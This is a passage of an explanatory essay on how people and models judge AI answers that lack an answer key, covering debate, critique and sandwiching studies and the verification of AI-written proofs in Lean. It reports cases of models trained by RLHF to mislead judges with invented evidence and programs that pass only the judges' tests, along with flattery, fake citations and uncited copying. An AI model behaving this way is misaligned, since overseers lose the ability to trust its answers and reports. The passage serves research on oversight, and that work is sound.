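By 22 September 2025, 144 of the 500 questions had an answer that passed the screening. Experts or the people who asked the questions could check the answers to 91 of these, and 10 were right. A common fault that the screening missed was citing references that do not exist. The 91 are not a random sample, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The share of the 144 questions with a right answer is between 7%, if all the unchecked answers are wrong, and 44%, if they are all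 right. The models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how many of the questions current models could solve.

Nie and colleagues tested their screening methods on Humanity's Last Exam, where they could compare the verdicts with an answer key. Only about 13% of the answers in that test were right. The most precise method, which required two models to agree, passed few answers, and 40% of those were right. It also rejected three-quarters of the right answers. These rates imply that the method was about 4.5 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one. A pass is therefore useful evidence, but it is too weak to establish correctness when most answers are wrong. Nie and colleagues also report that the method's verdicts were 85% accurate, but rejecting every answer would have been about 87% accurate.

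Errors in the exam's key affect these figures. If the key was wrong and the judges accepted a model's correct answer, the researchers counted that as the judges' mistake. The judges may therefore be somewhat more accurate than the figures suggest.

Simpler methods, in which one model judged an answer in a single step, were also biased. Gemini overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. The three-stage screening removed most of this bias, but different judges still ranked different models first, and without an answer key nobody could have told which ranking to believe. Nie and colleagues therefore use the screening to decide which answers are worth an expert's time, and they credit a model only after people have verified its answer.

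### Asking people about one error at a time

Experts may be unable to verify a long answer even when they have time for it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, propose giving people a smaller task. Confirming that a 50-page proof is correct may be beyond a mathematician who could easily see that one line does not follow from the line before. Their method works roughly as follows:

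1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
2. A second model looks for a mistake in that answer or a flaw in the question. If it finds one, the question is dropped.
3. The second model gives its own answer or admits that it cannot.
4. The first model either accepts this answer or names a specific error in it.
5. If they disagree, they may debate the point, and a panel of other models votes. People decide whenever the panel is not unanimous.

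An answer counts as correct if nobody shows that it contains an error. A statistical method like the one used in comparative judgement uses the results of many such contests to estimate how well each model answers and how hard its questions are.

The human adjudicator therefore rules on a single claim, such as whether a proposed counterexample really refutes a lemma, or says that the claim cannot be settled. This is much easier than solving the problem or following the whole answer, but the adjudicator must still understand the definitions and be able to check the disputed step. The method also assumes that the adjudicator never upholds a false objection. Reading the debate may help or mislead them.

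The method also requires that a short excerpt can reveal the error in a wrong answer. This is true of many mathematical mistakes, such as a slip in the algebra. An argument that overlooks a class of cases may look correct line by line, though a critic who notices the gap can point to one of the missing cases. The critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check, and the answerer loses if the objection succeeds. This rewards models for writing proofs that people can follow.

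A wrong answer may survive because the critic shares the mistake, and then no person sees it. People also never see a dispute if the whole panel makes the same error about it.

Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics with eight models. The scores were stable when they resampled the questions and correlated well with scores on conventional benchmarks. The rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. These are good signs, but conventional benchmarks cover problems for which people can write a key, however faulty, so the correlation is weaker evidence about problems for which they cannot. Disputes that the adjudicators cannot settle do not count towards the ranking, and the hardest problems are likely to produce the most such disputes.

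## How well do people judge AI answers to questions they cannot answer?

Most methods of grading answers without an answer key leave the hardest cases to a human judge. Researchers can measure how often the judge is right by using questions whose answers they know and the judge does not.

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives an idea of how far behind experts an intelligent outsider can be. David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average and having unrestricted web access. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they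 recognised in retrospect. Each question has four options, so if everyone guesses when they don't know, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

Half an hour of searching does not enable outsiders to write a reliable answer key. It might be enough for them to check someone else's answer, but GPQA did not test that. The hardest part of the set, called Diamond, is even weaker evidence about outsiders in general, because it contains only questions that most of them got wrong and both experts got right. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, and later models have improved substantially.

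### Experts above, judges below

Researchers often use a design called sandwiching to study people who check AI answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit it to Ajeya Cotra, who proposed it in 2021. The AI system sits between experts who know more than it does and judges who know less. The judges try to reach correct answers with the system's help. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers score the judges' answers against the experts' answer key. Samuel Bowman and colleagues used this design in 2022 and found that people who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone.

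The design only works on questions that somebody can already answer. Applying the result to an open problem requires assuming that judges miss errors there about as often. They may miss more, because an error that no expert can find is probably harder to see than one that experts find routinely. As models improve, there are also fewer subjects in which experts know enough to check the model's answers, as the design requires.

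Some researchers withhold something from the judge, such as the story that a question is about. They then don't need experts to write the answer key, because anyone can read the story. But an adviser can quote a missing document much more easily than it can supply the years of training that a person would need to judge a proof in an unfamiliar field.

### Training a model to win approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the language model may learn to reproduce whatever made those answers convincing.

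In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the one it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), too long to read properly in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

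For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model separately with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on this kind of question and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
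| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after the training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In one case, their verdicts became less accurate than a coin toss. The rates at which judges accepted wrong answers are measured values of q, the share of errors missed. A judge who misses 65% of errors needs nearly three times as many clean answers as one who misses none.

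The judges remained careful. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, so the students judging them relied more on testing. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A wrong program written for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, yet was easier to catch.

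The programs got past the students' tests because the model had been trained to pass similar ones. In a pilot, students had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

### Did ordinary training cause it?

Wen and colleagues described the effect as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the reward model did not have the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right. The language model had only the beginning of each story. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the originals and judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna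 and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and a newer model, which saw the full stories and could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but still cut the stories short, accuracy stayed near chance. They say that reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while getting worse at the real task, had already disappeared in that version. However, their definition requires accuracy to fall, and a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often judges would have accepted that model's errors.

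The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their setup as realistic. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that real raters have no time to check a long article for every answer. The second point describes raters fairly, but a model without access to the evidence can only learn to sound right, and a developer who noticed this would normally fix it.

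The programming result is better supported. The training cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Their criticism concerns where the misleading answers came from, not whether the judges made mistakes. People who had a few minutes, and in one task could run the code, accepted between 48% and 70% of the wrong answers from models trained to please judges like them. It remains unclear how often ordinary training produces such answers. The models were small and are now old, and Wen and colleagues did not test judges with more time or expertise.

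### Style, agreement and Tao's broken signal

Raters reward features other than correctness even when no experimenter has trained a model to exploit this tendency. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also describe a model that learned to write longer answers of lower quality after being trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site. On public sites that rank models by votes, anonymous visitors may spend only a minute comparing two answers, which is long enough to notice length and tone but rarely to check a fact.

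Raters also prefer answers they already agree with. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this in human preference data that Anthropic had published, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), which reviews the evidence. They also found that training AI systems to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model excessively flattering.

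Citations also give people a reason to trust an answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that people collecting preference data usually skip this expensive step. Unlike tone, though, a citation gives judges something they can check without knowing the subject. They can find out whether the paper exists, though not always whether it supports the claim.

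Experts, too, can no longer count on bad writing to reveal bad mathematics. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer as well, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he adds. AI-generated arguments look rigorous and convincing whether they are right or wrong, so he fears that mathematicians will accept false ones.

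Tao's old cue worked because authors who didn't know enough to get a proof right also didn't know enough to write it well. An editor could reject a bad manuscript after a page without finding the mistake, much as thesis examiners take careless presentation as a sign of careless research. If a model writes equally well whether or not its proof is correct, the editor has to find the mistake. However, Tao's remark is an experienced reader's judgement rather than a measurement.

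### Why a second adviser might help

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, hoping that lying would be harder than telling the truth. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain in a story sabotaged the engine, and he did not. The debater who says he did must account for every scene. The opponent can attack the weakest part of that account, such as a scene in which the captain was elsewhere, and the judge then has to settle only that point.

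This depends on the judge being able to decide the point that settles the debate. If the judge can't, the better debater wins. Neil Levy raised this objection to Alvin Goldman's proposal for judging experts by their arguments.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they cannot read. Two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge questioned it. Both kinds of transcript had the same word limit. People chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with a debate. In an earlier study, readers who had the text scored 89% on questions of this difficulty, though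 Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

They also varied how persuasive the advisers were, using language models as judges. For example, they generated 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to win. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. A skilled single adviser who has been given the wrong answer has no opponent to expose it, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

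The judges in the debate had an important advantage because they could verify part of the evidence without trusting the debaters. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only the marked quotations. A debater could therefore take a sentence out of context but could not pass off an invented one as verified. When the opponent produced a verified sentence that contradicted a claim, the judge needed no expertise to see who was right. Debaters arguing about surgery could quote textbooks in the same way, but a judge might not understand a quotation or know whether it applied to the patient in question.

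Julian Michael and colleagues had also found, in 2023, that judges did better with a debate than with one adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. That comparison favours debate, because a real chatbot normally chooses its own answer and is often right. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that let the adviser choose its answer, with weaker language models as judges. Debate then had no consistent advantage overall. Hearing the other side helped judges when the adviser was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

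A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues found that more capable model judges decided debates better, while more capable debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this shows skill in judging debates, because the questions did not get harder for the more capable judges, who may just have known more of the answers.

### Written critiques

A critique is a form of help that requires less work. One model writes an answer, another writes down what is wrong with it, and, as in Marro and colleagues' method, the judge only has to check the criticism. But Khan and colleagues note that a critique can also be hard to evaluate, in which case the judge may need a critique of the critique. Repeating this process produces something like a debate.

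A critic is also no help if it finds nothing. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shiven Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve. Wen and colleagues add that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though 2022 work on critiques by William Saunders and colleagues did. With a critic's help, a judge may catch more of the obvious errors but still miss the subtle ones in a persuasive model's answers.

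### Did the early judges evaluate anything?

A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it. In a paper at the AAAI conference in January 2026, Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A judge and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the judge never assesses an argument. Suppose a judge knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 47.5% alone. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the judge can answer and on the others. If the judge defers to the model only when they don't know the answer, together they score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. If the model improves until it knows everything the judge does, the judge adds nothing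 to the score.

The evidence for this explanation comes from the transcripts. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to end in a correct answer more often. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often however useful the conversation was. The pattern is what one would expect if people deferred, but it does not establish that they did. It also did not appear on questions about long texts, where the person and the model may have helped each other in a different way.

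### Two experiments with an adviser that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then chose two-option questions on subjects the judges would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the judges knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, without using the web. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The instructions suggested ways to question the model, such as clearing its memory and asking again to check for contradictions. Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

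Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its first answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, which is not significantly below 75%, while the others scored 69%, which is significantly below it.

The averages allow a rough reconstruction of where the judges went wrong. The model's first answer was wrong once for each person, or 192 times, and people got 72 of these questions right. It was right 576 times, and people failed to choose the right answer on about 103 of those. So they lost more by doubting correct answers than they gained by catching mistakes. Their agreement with the model's first answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, enough to raise the probability that the answer was right from 75% to about 80%. (The ratio would be slightly higher if some people ended exactly undecided.)

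Not all of the 72 successes came from good judgement, because in 20 the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together what it told them, or both. This is Aristotle's method for exposing a pretender, and it worked on GPT-3.5 some of the time. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would not work on a model with consistent false beliefs or a competent liar.

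Participants who had read arguments for both answers did significantly better when the model's first answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges.

The second experiment gave judges more time and a way to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a GPT-4-written list of things to look up. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's answer depended on one word meaning "cry" and another meaning "scream", and both words were on the list.

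The lists did not help. People with a list were right 73% of the time, and people without one were right 74% of the time. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might help. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that GPT-4's answers made judges more accurate than searching alone.

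After doing their own research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. This happened even in a second group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may feel they have confirmed the conclusion.

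Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may have been ones on which the web is misleading, so people might have been misled even if they had searched without seeing its answer. Researchers could test this by randomly showing some judges the model's answer before their search and others only afterwards. Under either explanation, an evaluator's increased confidence after 20 minutes of research is weak evidence that the answer is right.

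### What kind of help raised accuracy?

The table compares the human judges in these experiments with what they would have scored by always accepting the adviser.

| Help | What the judge lacked | Judges alone | Judges with help | Always accepting the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, one adviser | The story | 60% | 78% | 50% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | The story | 60% | 88% | No single adviser |
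| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | Specialist knowledge | 55% | 69% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation and both arguments | Specialist knowledge | 55% | 73% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, answer and web search | Specialist knowledge | 73%, with web search | 74% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, the same with a list of things to check | Specialist knowledge | 73%, with web search | 73% | 75% |

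Help worked best when judges could understand the subject but could not see the text, and could trust verified quotations from it. When judges lacked specialist knowledge, talking to the model made them more accurate, but no more accurate than the model alone. Part of this difference comes from the advisers, because it is easier to improve on an adviser that is wrong half the time than on one that is right three times out of four. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding the people usually lowered its performance.

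Judges should not simply defer to the AI. A judge who accepted every answer in Recchia and colleagues' experiments would have scored 75%, more than most participants did, but would have missed every error, and their approval would not have helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy matters to someone who wants good answers, but an evaluator of the model should care more about how acceptance differs between right and wrong answers. By that measure, hearing the case for both sides is the most promising help in these experiments, even where it left overall accuracy unchanged.

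All these experiments scored the judges on correctness, not on whether they could tell a solver that understood the subject from one that did not. In their debate experiments, Khan and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, and the same model argued ably for both the right one and the wrong one. A debater that answers objections well may show that it knows the story, but the judge cannot take this as a sign that it accepts the answer it is defending.

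An experiment on understanding would need a different answer key that recorded what each solver could do with a concept as well as which answers it got right. Mancoridis and colleagues' tests could provide one, since they identified models that defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. Researchers could ask people who do not know the concept to question both these models and models that had applied it correctly, then count how often they identified the models that had applied it correctly.

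## What did the AI-generated proofs of 2026 show?

In 2026 mathematicians had to judge AI-generated proofs outside any experiment, often of statements that nobody had proved before. They had faced a milder version of this problem after Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof combined a long written argument with computer calculations that nobody could check by hand. After several years the referees reported they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales then led a project to rewrite it as a formal proof, and in 2014 a computer finished checking every step.

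Hales's referees spent years checking one proof, and they could question its author. AI systems now produce proofs much faster than referees can read them.

### Ten problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, tests whether language models can prove the kind of results that come up in research. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes the first round, held in February 2026. The team took ten lemmas (minor theorems that help to prove larger ones) from its members' unreleased papers and gave anyone a week to prove them with AI. The models could not have seen the proofs, and the team knew that every lemma was true. But the graders could not rely on the existing proofs to mark the answers, because a model might prove a lemma in a new way, and someone then had to follow the new argument.

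In the team's own tests, the best public models had proved two of the ten lemmas. During the week, groups that combined several models added only one more. OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that OpenAI claimed six proofs. By mid-March, Howlett counted five proofs from OpenAI and six from Google that appeared correct, though experts still disagreed about one of Google's. According to Scientific American, experts began questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers came out. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

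OpenAI attempted all ten lemmas. If five of its proofs were right, a reader who knew only that the model had offered a complete-looking proof should have given that proof about a 50% chance of being correct.

The mistakes were hard to find because people seldom make them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury the crucial error in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said you would think nobody who knew the meaning of the words could make some of the mistakes. A referee can usually skim the routine steps of a human proof safely, because a competent author rarely goes wrong there, but a referee who does the same with a model's proof will miss more errors.

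For the second round, the team ran the systems itself so that nobody could help the systems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not published, and 30 mathematicians vetted the answers from four systems. The best system solved six of the ten problems. A group at the Swiss university ETH had built it by having chatbots from three companies check and improve ChatGPT's answers. There were three problems that no system solved. The rules excluded unreleased models, such as the one Google had used in February.

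Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, since six successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. The title of Castelvecchi's article also claims more than the test could show. People had solved all ten problems, but only because the team had asked each researcher for one they had already solved. Nobody tested how many of the other nine each researcher could have solved.

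The graders' knowledge of the literature affected what they could conclude about understanding. Several models solved one problem by adapting an earlier paper on a similar one. Lauren Williams, a member of the team, said that some answers copied the paper's notation and, line by line, some of its phrases, without citing it. Such copying makes a correct proof much weaker evidence that the model understood the problem. Graders who did not know the earlier paper would have credited the models with its idea.

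First Proof needed 30 experts to check at most 40 answers, all to problems that somebody had already solved. Checking hundreds of proofs of new theorems this way would take far more experts, so AI companies have turned to formal proof.

### What Lean certifies

In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, results it has already checked and Lean's basic axioms. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof. If Lean accepts a proof that does not use "sorry" or add new axioms, the theorem follows as written. As with an interactive proof, the reader does not have to trust the solver or follow its reasoning.

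People must still determine whether the theorem written in Lean is the one the author announced, and whether the paper accompanying the Lean code is correct.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) gives simple examples of both kinds of failure. In one, a hypothetical AI system should translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, so Lean can accept a proof of the wrong one.

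A subtler example involves a quantity that does not exist. In a simplified version, suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as one. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because every natural number n equals n + 0, so r is undefined. But Lean has a function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers and, by convention, returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the theorem. To notice the problem, a reader has to know the convention and see that the set is empty. Studying the proof would not help, because the algebra is correct.

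### How a wrong proof became a right one

Bastounis and colleagues' main example of the second failure is a theorem that a school pupil could check:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1.

They wrote a faulty proof of it. The proof claims that −1 is a double root of p and 1 is a single root, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that this is never negative because neither factor is. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, but p(0) = 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is less than 1.

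They then gave this proof to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean so that Lean would accept it. ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it had found the correct roots. In fact 1 is the double root, so

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The theorem is true because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1. Someone who heard only that ChatGPT had put the proof into Lean and Lean had accepted it might conclude that the written proof was sound.

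This happens because of how the proofs are translated. The AI system drafts a formal proof, using the written one as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the draft proves the theorem but never compares it with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Acceptance by Lean is therefore conclusive evidence for the formal theorem but much weaker evidence for the paper. If the formal statement correctly expresses the paper's theorem, acceptance shows that the theorem is true. But if the system would have found a formal proof just as easily from a faulty paper, its success does not help a reader judge whether the paper's argument is sound.

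Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They mean that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether all the quantities it mentions exist and so whether anyone can translate it faithfully. This worst-case result does not prevent a person from checking the translation of a particular theorem, as mathematicians do when they compare its definitions with the usual ones.

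Still, large-scale translations have gone badly. In spring 2026, according to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. In its paper, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who looked could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

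### OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether their solutions always remain well behaved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalising and checking it took another 17. Hales's project had taken about 11 years. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, and the published papers narrowed its original claim.

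OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of an operation's output and its first m derivatives in terms of the size of the input and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of the input, so it is weaker. The difference arises because the two proofs sum different infinite series.

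A second estimate, used as a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same, differs between the paper and the Lean version in both content and method. The paper's version depends on one measure of how far apart the two solutions are. The Lean version also depends on how steeply the gap between them changes from place to place, and it does not obviously imply the paper's version.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. These differences do not cast doubt on the formal theorem, because Lean accepted it without the paper's stronger lemma. The risk is that a mathematician will use that lemma elsewhere, believing that Lean has checked it.

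OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That is plausible, but it would mean that the formal proof does not verify the written one. Hansen himself believes that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. The evidence for the theorem is therefore strong, but the paper, which is the part that people can hope to learn from, still needs ordinary refereeing.

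ChatGPT helped with the comparison. The researchers told it which passages worried them, and it described each mismatch in about three minutes. They then checked its findings by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. AI systems may therefore help experts find unfaithful translations, although Meta's experience suggests that experts shouldn't leave the whole check to them.

### The 722 manuscripts

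On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them when OpenAI evaluated it on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in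 an internal audit.

The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This figure includes only errors that somebody noticed within about a day, and nobody knows what share of all the errors that was, so it is not an estimate of the error rate.

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in the release have a formal proof in Lean. That is about 300 results if each manuscript has one main result, and an Information Age article by the mathematician Melissa Lee (2026) gives the same number. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a formal proof could contain errors.

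Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, which he believes would have been much more useful because readers could have concentrated on whether the theorems were the right ones.

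Coverage also varies between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin. Terence Tao worried that polished writing no longer shows that a proof is right, and with these manuscripts bad writing may no longer be a sign of error either. If one of the papers Bauerschmidt would have deleted has a correct formal proof, deleting it would be a false negative, like the two mathematicians' dismissal of Ramanujan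 as a crank.

Lee also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and its response described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". That may be correct, but models grading without an answer key reject many correct answers, so the response justifies checking that paper more closely but not dismissing it.

To judge the model's reliability, mathematicians would also need to know about its failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The 722 manuscripts are those OpenAI considered significant enough to release. Even if all of them are correct, their number does not show how often the model succeeds on an open problem, or how often it produces a convincing but wrong proof.

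### Is it Yang–Mills theory?

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiment, but mathematicians want a proof that the theory exists, meaning that its equations define something consistent without approximations. Proving this is the first part of another Millennium Prize problem. The second part is proving that the theory has a mass gap, which means its lightest particle has mass greater than zero.

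On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. The physicists Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov agreed to examine it before its release. The written proof was 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version was about a million lines. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

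A week later they said they were satisfied and released the Lean code. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to an article carried by Mint.

In their statement of 25 November about the check, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

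A formal theorem can be weaker than the claim it is meant to support. Suppose a solver claims to have found a prime number above a million, but the theorem in Lean states only that the number is odd and above a million. Lean would accept a valid proof of this whether or not the number was prime. An evaluator who noticed the gap could state the missing condition and ask for a proof that the number meets it. The committee did much the same for a far more difficult object.

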